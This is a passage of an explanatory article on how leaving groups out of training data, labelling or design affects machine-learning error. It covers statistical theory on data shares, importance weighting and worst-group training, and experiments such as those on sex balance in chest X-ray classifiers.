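# Participation and Representativeness as Sources of Bias and Generalisation Failure in Machine Learning

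## What participation and representativeness mean

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. Developers gather records of people, such as photographs, medical files, speech or ratings of a chatbot's answers, and run a program that finds patterns in them. They then apply the result, called a model, to other people. No developer can record everyone, so some people always stand in for the rest. Since the 2010s, a good deal of research, and lately some law, has been based on the idea that if developers leave a group out, the model will make more mistakes about its members or fail to reflect what they want.

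A group here is a set of people who share an attribute, such as age, sex, language, country or skin type. Participation means taking part in making a system, as a source of data, a judge of its outputs or a designer.

### Average error and group error

A model contains adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, a program gives the model examples with known answers, compares its outputs with those answers, and computes a penalty, called the loss, for each difference. The program averages the losses, shifts the numbers slightly to lower the average, and repeats this many times. The standard procedure does not take into account whom the examples came from.

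Suppose 1,000 people use a speech recogniser. The system gets 4% of words wrong for the 950 who have the majority accent, and 40% for the 50 who have a minority accent. If everyone talks equally much, the average error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 40% = 5.8%, which looks low. The 4% and 40% are group errors, meaning the model's average error on the members of one group. The weights 0.95 and 0.05 are population shares (γ), the fraction of the people served who belong to each group.

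Training uses different weights, the data shares (α), which are the fractions of the training data that come from each group. If those are also 0.95 and 0.05, cutting the majority's error by one percentage point lowers the average training error by 0.95 points, and the same cut for the minority lowers it by 0.05 points. When lowering one group's error raises the other's, each point of majority error therefore counts 19 times as much as a point of minority error.

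Real speech recognisers make systematically more errors on minority accents. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) traces gaps of this kind to the practice of minimising average loss. It adds that the gaps can grow, because users whom the system serves badly give up on it and stop supplying data, so the next version learns from even fewer of them. The paper proposes keeping the same data but training to minimise the loss of the worst-off group. In a trial of an autocomplete tool on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, this raised the satisfaction of minority users. A group's poor results can therefore come partly from what developers choose to minimise, rather than from who is in the data.

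Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training to see whether it generalises, meaning that it performs well on cases outside the training data. But the held-back examples usually come from the same pool as the training data, so a group missing from one set is missing from both. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) examined 32 papers from the datasets track of a leading machine-learning conference and found that 34% built on or combined existing datasets and 31% collected web data. They argue that majority groups dominate the score when datasets are built in these ways.

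One example is a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of Portuguese from the web would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and *bicha*, a slur in Brazil, is an ordinary word for a queue in Portugal. A detector could score well on that sample and still flag people in Portugal for mentioning a queue. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ from the data it learned from.

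### Where people drop out

Some people never enter the records. Sapiezynski (2024) reports five field tests covering 15 data brokers, firms that compile and sell profiles of consumers. People with higher incomes or addresses in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one. Whole regions can also be nearly absent. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* that only 2.5% of the 2024 publications on electronic health records dealt with Africa, which has 18.6% of the world's population. Because this figure counts publications rather than patients, it is a rough guide to whose records researchers use.

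Other people are included, but their records contain mistakes. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) varied the number of wrong labels in training and test data. The errors distorted measures of how a model treats different groups, particularly for minority groups. One such measure was group calibration, which checks whether outcomes the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time within a group. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels did not remove the effect. A model can therefore perform badly for a group that has its full share of the data, and errors in the test labels can hide this.

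Developers of language models also deliberately remove text they regard as low quality from the huge web collections they start with. *AboutMe* (2024) examined ten filters for quality and for English. Some score a page by its similarity to a reference collection that the developers consider good, and others apply fixed rules. Both methods affect groups unequally. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reviews earlier findings that the quality filter for the language model GPT-3 favoured text from wealthier, larger and urban schools, and that the word blocklist behind C4, a widely used web dataset, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalised identities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) adds that open training collections often both underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

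The remaining points of exclusion concern who makes judgments more than whose records are collected. Developers pay people to label examples. For chatbots, they also collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more outputs a person preferred. They use these data for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A community may have written much of the training text but include none of the people who label examples or compare outputs. It may also have no members among the designers, who decide what the system should predict, which mistakes count as serious, and whether to build it at all.

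### Wrong facts and wrong preferences

A prediction failure occurs when there is a correct answer and the model gets it wrong, as when a speech recogniser writes down a word that a speaker with a minority accent never said. A preference failure occurs when a model acts on other people's values or tastes in a group that doesn't share them. For example, if developers fine-tune a chatbot on the ratings of people who like blunt answers, it may get every fact right and still annoy nearly everyone in a community that finds bluntness rude. Groups can also disagree on more serious matters, such as whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, the subject of an online survey called the Moral Machine.

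Distinguishing these failures matters in practice. Adding recordings of an accent gives a speech recogniser more to learn from and need not make it worse for other speakers. But people's preferences can conflict. If one chatbot has to serve both people who want bluntness and people who hate it, its developers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's stated preferences into one decision or one model. Under some rules, developers can count a minority's preferences in full and still give that minority nothing it asked for.

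### What "representative" has meant

The usual complaint about a dataset is that it is not representative. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word "representative" through more than a century of argument and found that it has no single meaning.

In 1895 the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could represent the whole. Official statistics then relied on complete counts, and one critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts". Kiaer wanted the sample to be an approximate miniature of the population. A surveyor could choose people by an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of the surname, so that nobody's preferences shaped the choice, or use the census to match the sample to known proportions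 of districts and industries. In 1926 the institute endorsed both random selection and deliberate matching.

Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper did much to settle the dispute in favour of random selection. It also changed how the word "representative" was used, because Neyman required the method, rather than the sample, to be representative. In the theory that grew from this work, a surveyor may interview a disproportionate number of people from a small region, as long as the surveyor knows each person's chance of selection and uses it to weight the answers. The resulting sample can be sound in Neyman's sense even though it is not the miniature of the population that Kiaer required.

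Outside statistics, "representative" often just meant typical. In 1929 the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, which they had picked to be as representative as possible of American life. They left the town's Black residents out of their results, but readers still took the book as a portrait of the country.

The case in Chasalow and Levy's history most relevant to participation is US crop reporting. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers to estimate the harvest around them, and it valued them because they judged better than the average farmer. In the 1920s, after doubts about accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms. Random sampling came later. It represented farmers better, but they took less part, because they were now data points rather than correspondents with a lasting tie to the department.

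Machine learning inherited this ambiguity. Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" can mean that a group's share of the data is smaller than its share of the population. It can also mean that the group is so small that a model performs badly on it even when its share is correct, in which case the remedy is to collect more data on the group than its population share would require. Similarly, in calls for participatory design, a representative panel may be one that is varied, one that mirrors the population, or one that deliberately gives more seats to people whom others have ignored. Chasalow and Levy advise that the word usually needs qualification. It follows that data or participants should be called representative only of a stated population, on stated attributes.

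### A number for it

Medical researchers measure representativeness in the proportional sense with the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which is a group's share of the sample divided by its share of the population. This is α/γ when the sample is a training set and the population is the people served. By convention, a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 counts as adequate. Wang and colleagues report that, as of April 2025, people of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants in studies that search the human genome for variants linked to disease, but 15.5% of the world's population. The ratio for this group was therefore 1.1 / 15.5 ≈ 0.07, about a fourteenth of proportional representation.

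| Ancestry | Share of participants | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 87.0% | 9.0% | 9.7 |
| East Asian | 5.1% | 20.0% | 0.26 |
| African | 1.1% | 15.5% | 0.07 |
| South Asian and other Asian | 0.4% | 33.8% | 0.01 |

The shares come from study samples totalling about 1.83 billion participants, so the same people must often appear in several studies. No plausible correction for this overlap would bring these ratios near 1.

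How well represented a group appears depends on the denominator. *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?* divides each group's share of participants by its census share, whereas *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* divides it by the group's share of the people who have the disease. Disease share seems the better denominator for a treatment, but it depends on who gets a diagnosis. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* warns that prevalence figures will be too low for women where doctors built the diagnostic criteria around male patients. It also mentions two osteoporosis trials that enrolled only women, although men have about 18% of cases. The ratio for men is zero, but the ratio for women is 100 / 82 ≈ 1.22, barely outside the accepted band,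 so anyone who computed only the women's ratio could easily miss the exclusion of men.

A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee enough data. A group that makes up 1% of the population and 1% of a 5,000-person dataset contributes 50 people, which may be too few to learn anything from. Wang and colleagues also cite an objection from the statistician Harsh Parikh and co-authors that such ratios can overemphasise attributes that are irrelevant to the result and miss the kinds of people for whom there is too little data to support an estimate.

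### When there is no prediction

Besides the data used to build them, most models need data about each person they are applied to. The economist Catherine Tucker has argued that policy neglects people for whom such data are missing. Algorithmic exclusion happens when a system has too little input about a person to return any output, whereas a biased prediction is an output that is wrong or skewed. *Algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2023) introduced the idea, and *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) turned it into a proposal for legislators.

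Tucker compares a model that lacks data about the person it is assessing to satellite navigation in a tunnel, which cannot help the driver without a current location, even if its map is flawless. A lender's model that needs five years of formal income history cannot assess a worker paid in cash, however many such workers were in its training data. US credit files have traditionally included mortgage payments but not rent. This omission disproportionately affects Black households, which in 2023 occupied 19% of rented homes and 8% of owner-occupied ones.

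An ordinary audit can miss this kind of exclusion. If a model scores 60 of 100 applicants and gets 57 right, its error rate is 5%, which leaves out the 40 people without a score. Statistical guesses can fill the gaps only when the system has some information about the person, and Tucker reports that in practice many commercial systems return nothing.

Some of the examples fit less well than others. Tucker cites the American system that allocated early COVID-19 vaccines using a 2018 survey that undercounts some groups. That system did produce outputs, though from faulty totals, and the undercount figures Tucker gives come from the 2020 census, not that survey. Tucker also accepts that a missing prediction can benefit someone, for instance when the system is meant to find people to deport, and exempts people who choose to stay out of databases.

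### What European law asks for

European Union law requires representative data for AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must judge this against the system's intended purpose, including the people or groups it is meant to be used on, and must take account of the place and setting of use. They must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data. The article names the population, as Chasalow and Levy would wish, but it sets no ratio and does not define how much is sufficient.

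These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also widened the circumstances in which companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Such data is often necessary to compute a model's error on a particular group.

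### The claim in testable form

The claim that leaving groups out causes bias is too vague to test. A more precise version compares two models built in the same way, except that only one includes a named group's data or judgments. The claim is then that the model without them has a higher group error on new members of that group or, on matters of preference, agrees less often with what those members say they want.

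The comparison uses two models for the same group because a group can have a high error for reasons unrelated to participation. For example, its recordings may be noisier or its disease harder to detect. For prediction, the claim fails when adding the group's data leaves its error unchanged, or when adding the same amount of data from other people helps just as much. For preferences, it fails when the model matches the group's wishes no better after its members have given input.

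Finding one group that a model serves worse than others, even though developers included it at or above its population share, would disprove the common assumption that inclusion is enough to fix unequal performance.

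## Statistical theory: why a missing group can mean more errors

### Average error as a weighted sum

The speech recogniser's average error was a sum of group errors weighted by population shares, and the same sum works for any number of groups. If γ_g is the population share of group g and R_g is the model's error on that group, the average error is

R = γ_1 × R_1 + γ_2 × R_2 + …

Training instead weights each group's errors by the group's share of the data, α_g, so errors on a group with no data have no effect on training.

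To see how this favours large groups, suppose a model has to output a single number for everyone. The right number is +1 for nine users in ten and −1 for the rest, and the loss is the squared distance from the right number. The output with the lowest average loss is the mean, 0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.2² = 0.04 and the minority a loss of 1.8² = 3.24. An output of 0 would give both groups a loss of 1, but would raise the average loss from 0.36 to 1. If the loss is the distance itself instead of its square, the best output is the median. The median is +1 whenever the first group is larger, so even a minority of 49% gets the same model as if it had supplied no data.

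*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* uses a version of this example with two equal groups to study what happens when badly served users leave. Under squared loss, the output is 0 and both groups have an error of 1. But if the chance that a user stays falls exponentially with that user's error, this balance is unstable. If one group happens to become larger, the output moves towards it, more of the other group leaves, and the imbalance grows. In a separate simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost no data came from one of them.

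The compromise is unnecessary if a person's group can be determined from the input and the model is flexible enough to treat the groups differently. The model can then output +1 for one group and −1 for the other, making both errors zero whatever the groups' shares. A small group's remaining problem is then a shortage of examples.

### Different inputs and different rules

A missing group can differ from the people in the data in its inputs, in the rule that links inputs to correct answers, or in both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter for a new user. Everyone receives different email, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam. Similarly, an unhappy buyer might call a fryer's lid "defective" and a novel's characters "hackneyed", but both words indicate a bad review.

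Covariate shift occurs when the inputs differ between training and use but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), it arises naturally when people collect data for generic use or select it in a biased way. Error can still be high under a shared rule, because a model can learn the rule only for inputs like those in its training data. For example, a classifier trained only on book reviews has no chance to learn the word "defective".

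With the Portuguese hate-speech detector, the rule itself differs between Brazil and Portugal, and no amount of Brazilian text would reveal this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the general argument. If two possible worlds have identical training data, but the missing group's right answers are opposite for some inputs, any training method produces the same model in both worlds, so it must fail in at least one of them. Sometimes an extra input solves the problem. A detector that also receives the writer's country can apply one rule to everybody, but it still needs examples from Portugal to learn that rule.

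### A limit on the error for a missing group

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on a model's error in a population that supplied none of its labelled training data. For models that give yes-or-no answers, it takes this form:

error on the missing group ≤ error on the included group + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The first term is the one developers normally measure and try to reduce.

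The divergence measures how much the two groups' inputs differ, counting only differences that matter for the type of model in use. Two models of that type may disagree with each other at different rates on the included group's inputs and on the missing group's. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates for any pair of such models. Developers can estimate it without knowing any right answers, by training a classifier to tell the two groups' inputs apart. The more easily the classifier does so, the larger the divergence.

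The sampling term accounts for the error in this estimate from using a finite number of inputs. It equals 4√[(2d × log 2m + log(2/ε)) / m], where m is the number of inputs from each group, ε is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of model is.

Finally, λ is the lowest error any single model can achieve when its errors on the two groups are added together. If the groups follow conflicting rules, no model does well on both, and λ is large.

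The proof compares the model with the best joint model. The model's error on the missing group is at most the best joint model's error there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the included group by at most half the divergence. Wherever the two disagree on the included group, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the limit, before the allowance for sampling.

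Suppose a model errs on 5% of the included group and half the divergence is 0.10. Suppose the best joint model errs on 6% of the included group and 4% of the missing one, so λ is 0.10. Leaving out the sampling term, the error on the missing group is at most 25% (5% + 10% + 10%). This is only an upper bound, so a group missing from the data could have a high error rate, but its actual rate could also be much lower.

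The ceiling is often too high to be useful in practice. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon reviews, using classifiers for which d was 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each product type, the sampling term alone is nearly 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. However, they found that training on more distant product types gave higher errors, which is consistent with the theory.

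More fundamentally, nobody can estimate λ without labelled examples from the missing group. Ben-David and colleagues treated it as negligible for reviews, which is reasonable because people praise and complain about books and clothes in much the same way. For a group whose symptoms or dialect nobody has studied, the same assumption could hide the problem developers need to find.

They also considered what to do when the target group supplies a little data of its own, alongside plentiful data from other people that are slightly wrong for the group. For their review classifiers, with a total mismatch between product types of 0.715, the turning point was 1,601 / 0.715² ≈ 3,130 examples from the target group. With more than that, it is better in theory to ignore the other source, even if its supply is unlimited.

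### How error falls as a group's data grow

To predict how much a group gains as more of its members enter the data, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling model:

group error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total number of training examples. The other symbols are constants that depend on the task and the training method, and σ, τ and δ may differ between groups.

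The form is easiest to see in a case where it can be derived. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure from k measurements such as age and weight. Each measurement has the same effect in every group, but each group has its own baseline. Everyone's data help to estimate the shared effects, whereas only the group's own members help to estimate its baseline. Let s² be the variation between individuals that the measurements do not explain. The expected squared error for a group is then roughly

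s² × (1/n_g + k/n + 1)

The term with n_g comes from uncertainty about the baseline, and the term with n comes from uncertainty about the shared effects. The final term, s², remains however much data anyone collects. These three terms correspond to the σ, τ and δ terms respectively, with p and q both equal to 1.

The exponents p and q set how fast the errors shrink. Halving a group's group-specific error takes twice as much data from that group when p is 1, and four times as much when p is 0.5. Rolf and colleagues built on *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which used a similar curve for each group but had no term for data from other groups.

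### The best data share

Suppose developers can afford a fixed number of examples and want the lowest average error over the population. The τ and δ terms do not depend on the mix, so only the σ terms matter. Adding one example from group g lowers the average error by about p × γ_g × σ_g² / n_g^(p+1). If this gain were larger for one group than for another, swapping an example between them would lower the average further. At the best mix the gains are therefore equal, which gives

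best α_g ∝ (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so developers compute the right-hand side for each group and scale the results to add up to 1.

If a minority makes up 10% of the population, p = 1, and σ² = 100 for both groups, the right-hand sides are √(0.1 × 100) ≈ 3.16 for the minority and √(0.9 × 100) ≈ 9.49 for the majority. The minority's best share of 10,000 examples is therefore 3.16 / (3.16 + 9.49), or 25%, rather than 10%.

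| Minority's data share | Minority's σ term | Majority's σ term | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Raising the minority's share of the examples from 10% to 25% cuts its term from 0.10 to 0.04. The majority's term rises only from 0.011 to 0.013, because the majority loses just 1,500 of its 9,000 examples. When the mix matches the population, adding one minority example lowers the average nine times as much as adding one majority example, even though minority members are only a tenth of the population.

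A developer who cares only about the average thus has a reason to over-represent the minority. Even an equal split does no worse on average than the proportional mix. With the 25% share, however, the minority's term is still three times the majority's. Minimising the larger of the two terms would require a 50% share here.

Rolf and colleagues proved a more general version. When σ is the same for every group, any group whose population share is at or below the average should have a data share at least as large as its population share. The same is true of some groups above the average. For example, with p = 1 and population shares of 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, the second group's best data share is about 35%.

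The worked example assumes, however, that σ is the same for both groups. If the minority's σ² were less than a ninth of the majority's, the minority's best share would fall below 10%, because a few examples would be enough to learn what is particular to it.

### Where the argument fails

If σ is zero for every group, the mix has no effect on error. This happens when the same rule holds for everyone and the model can learn it equally well from anyone's data. An extra example from the group then helps exactly as much as one from someone outside it, which is one of the outcomes that would refute the claim about participation. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connects such cases to how much the groups overlap in a model's internal representation.

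The scaling model applies only above some minimum number of examples per group. At n_g = 0 it gives an infinite error, so it cannot describe a group that is entirely absent. It also assumes that data from other groups never increase a group's error, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception. They also warn that quite different constants can fit the same results, so a calculated best share is only a rough guide.

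More data cannot reduce δ. Chen and colleagues explain why by splitting a group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the part that depends on which people were in the training sample, and more examples reduce it. Bias arises when the type of model is too simple for the group's pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the error that remains because the recorded inputs do not determine the answer, as when two patients have identical records and only one of them dies. Developers can reduce noise only by measuring something else. If it is greater in one group than in another, they can equalise the errors only by taking new measurements or by accepting a model that is worse than the best available.

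Measurement errors can also hurt groups unequally, even when they are equally common in every group. Random errors in an input make the fitted relationship between that input and the outcome flatter than the true one. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that this distorts predictions most for a group whose average input is far from the population average. A majority group is affected less because it pulls the population average towards its own.

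Training mixes far from equal can also work about as well as equal shares. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied a simple classification task with four groups. They calculated the best linear classifier for each training mix directly, so a shortage of examples did not affect the results. The mix mattered because some mixes made an irrelevant feature look informative, much as a lake in the background might seem to identify a waterbird. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 0.921 across the four groups. A tenth of the 117,649 mixes they tried scored above 0.918, including some that were far from equal. The change that would raise a given mix's accuracy fastest was often not a step towards equal shares.

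### Importance weighting

Developers who cannot collect more data can use importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on every example from group g by γ_g/α_g. If a minority makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of 10,000 examples, each of its 100 examples gets a weight of 10, and each majority example gets a weight of about 0.91. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the population's average loss, meaning it is right on average over many possible samples.

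It is also less stable, because 100 people stand for 1,000 and anything odd about them counts tenfold. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri showed in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that the variance of the weights depends directly on the mismatch between the two populations. For groups, this variance is the sum of γ_g²/α_g, minus 1, which is zero when the data shares match the population shares. In this example it is 0.82, and it would be 9.8 if the minority's data share were 0.1%.

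In one of their tests, the training points were much more tightly clustered than the points the model would be used on. Even with 5,000 training points, the weighted method still had an error close to 50%, about the same as guessing. With a milder mismatch, it learned the task fairly quickly. The method fails under the larger mismatch because a tightly clustered sample contains very few points from the outer region, and those few get enormous weights. Cortes and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a handful of points outweighs all the others.

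Giving a group more weight is therefore a poor substitute for collecting more data from it. Rolf and colleagues proved that when a group's weight is too high relative to how much its losses vary, developers can lower the weight and collect more examples from the group to get the same expected estimate with less variance. The result applies to estimating the loss of a fixed model, which is only one part of training.

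Even perfect weights would only reproduce the population's average, which is closer to the majority's value. In the example with +1 and −1, the minority already had its proportional share of the data, so every weight would be 1 and the output would stay at 0.8.

### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average with a different target. Developers look for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

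minimise, over all models, the largest of R_1, R_2, …

In the +1 and −1 example, this gives an output of 0. The minority's error falls from 3.24 to 1, but the majority's rises from 0.04 to 1, and the average error rises. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists healthcare, recommendation and language processing among the method's applications.

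Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical version. The program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group according to the example's loss, and rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses have more influence on training until their losses fall.

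At first the method barely helped on two of three tasks. Large neural networks can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves every group's training loss close to zero and no worst group to improve. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair, both standard training and the new method got only 41.1% of the worst group right on new photographs. The smallest group in the data was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. Importance weighting has the same problem, because multiplying a loss near zero by a larger weight still gives a loss near zero.

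The remedy was stronger regularisation, which restricts a model so that it cannot fit every training example. Developers can penalise large values of the model's adjustable numbers or stop training early. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the worst-performing group of celebrities was 86.7% under the new method and 37.8% under standard training. Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately and added a comparison in which all groups counted equally during training. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, with average accuracy in brackets.

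| Task | Standard training | Equal group weights | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

All three methods used the same data. On the hair task, changing the method raised the worst group's accuracy by 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 2 points, with no new participants. However, most of the groups in these tests were combinations such as waterbirds photographed on land, chosen because a misleading clue would cause errors on them, rather than groups of people in the ordinary sense.

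This version requires a group label for every training example, which developers often lack. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* avoids the labels by giving more weight to whichever examples have high losses. Mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses, so they can gain weight. The developer must choose how far the weighted mix of data may differ from the original mix. To guarantee protection for a group with data share α, that distance must be (1/α − 1)². It is 81 for a group with 10% of the data and 9,801 for one with 1%, and no finite distance is enough for a group with no data.

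## Experiments that vary a group's share of the training data

To find out whether leaving a group out causes errors, researchers can train the same model repeatedly, changing only the group's share of a fixed number of training examples. They then measure each group's error on people who were not in the training data. Because the total is fixed, each example added from the group replaces one from someone else, so the experiment shows whether the group's own data reduce its error more than other people's data do. If the total could grow, a lower error might only reflect having more data.

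Many of these studies use medical images and report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

### What happens as a group disappears

Rolf and colleagues ran the experiment in 2021 on five datasets, varying the training set from entirely one group to entirely the other.

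| Data | Groups | Task | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Animals; vehicles | Does it move by air or by land? | 10,000 |
| Skin lesions | Patients aged 55 or over; younger patients | Is the lesion malignant? | 4,092 |
| Book reviews | History; fantasy | What rating did the reader give? | 50,000 |
| Online courses | Students with at most secondary education; others | Did the student earn a certificate? | 3,897 |
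| 1994 US census | Women; men | Is the person's income above $50,000? | 10,771 |

On the photographs, the average error over the population rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. On the skin images, it rose when less than 20% of the images came from older patients. Extreme proportions had less effect on the other three datasets, although the best mix always contained some examples of both groups.

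Except when a group's share of the training data was very small or very large, changing that share barely affected the average error, but it could considerably change the errors for individual groups. Developers can therefore often choose a mix of data that reduces the error for a group on which the model performs poorly, while barely raising the average error.

Reweighting and worst-group training helped most when one group was almost absent from the data, and they added little once the data had a good mix of groups. Giving the scarce group extra weight had little effect on the course and census data, and it increased the error on the book reviews. Including each example's group as an input could also make the scarce group's error rise more steeply as its share fell, probably because the model had too few examples to learn anything specific to that group.

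Rolf and colleagues also fitted their scaling model to the results to see whose data each group benefited from. On the photographs, almost all the improvement came from a group's own examples. On the skin images, older patients gained little from younger patients' data, but younger patients gained from older patients' data. For the reviews, courses and census records, the total amount of data mattered more than the amount from the group itself.

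In one trial, recommendations based on such fits varied widely. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to estimate the best mix of genres for a set of 40,000. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either equal or proportional shares.

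Training on data from other people can also make a model less accurate for a group. The skin images came from several separate studies, one of which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. When Rolf and colleagues removed that study's images, AUROC on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though the model had 44% less training data. Adding a large, convenient source to a small, relevant one may therefore make a model worse for the people it is meant for.

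### Sex and chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained networks to recognise 14 diseases using a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with women supplying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They used the same number of cases of each disease for both sexes and repeated the experiment on 20 random divisions of the data.

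Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained only on men's X-rays performed worse on women than networks trained only on women's X-rays, and the reverse was true for men. Even when the minority sex supplied 25% of the images, its average score was significantly lower than with an equal split. Raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% brought no significant gain. The pattern was the same with two other types of network and in CheXpert, a second large X-ray collection.

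Three years later, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the same two collections and appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. For most diseases, models did not do better on whichever sex dominated the training data, as they should have if imbalance were the only cause of unequal performance. For pneumothorax (collapsed lung), models scored higher on men in the NIH data even when every training image came from a woman. In CheXpert, they scored higher on women whatever the mix of sexes in the training data.

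The NIH collection has between 1 and 184 images per patient, so a few very ill people could dominate training. Weng and colleagues used one image per patient, kept each sex's real disease rates and trained a separate model for each disease. Larrazabal and colleagues used many images of the same people and equalised the number of cases.

However, much of the disagreement comes from the questions they asked. Larrazabal and colleagues asked whether women's results improve when more women are in the training data, while Weng and colleagues asked whether men and women end up with equal results. Weng and colleagues also found that a sex's share of the data affected its results, strongly for some diseases, but noted that in the 2020 results some groups did poorly even when the model had trained only on them. Both findings can be true, because adding women's images can help women without closing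 the gap. Inclusion alone does not guarantee equal performance. In the NIH pneumothorax results, the model did worse on women than on men even when women made up 100% of the training data.

Anatomy is one possible explanation for the gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can cast a shadow over part of the lungs and mislead even human radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting off the lower two-fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. Anatomy also cannot easily explain why the gap reversed between the two collections.

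When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the models had been trained on. This suggests that the gaps come from the NIH test images or their labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) identifies the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, as one possible cause. In both collections, models were more likely to miss pneumothorax in patients without a drain, and they did worse on patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. If recorded cases in one sex more often include a drain, a model will seem better at diagnosing that sex. Adding images of the other sex would not necessarily fix this, and the patients the model misses are the untreated ones who most need a diagnosis.

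Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Computer programs produced the labels in these collections from radiologists' written reports. A common labelling method could record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous scan had shown a disease. Weng and colleagues found much higher scores when they favoured images with a positive label than when they chose images at random, and took this as evidence that many "no finding" labels are wrong. If such errors are more common for one sex, an experiment that varies only the proportion of each sex in the training data will give misleading results about how well the model works for that sex.

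### Groups for which the mix hardly matters

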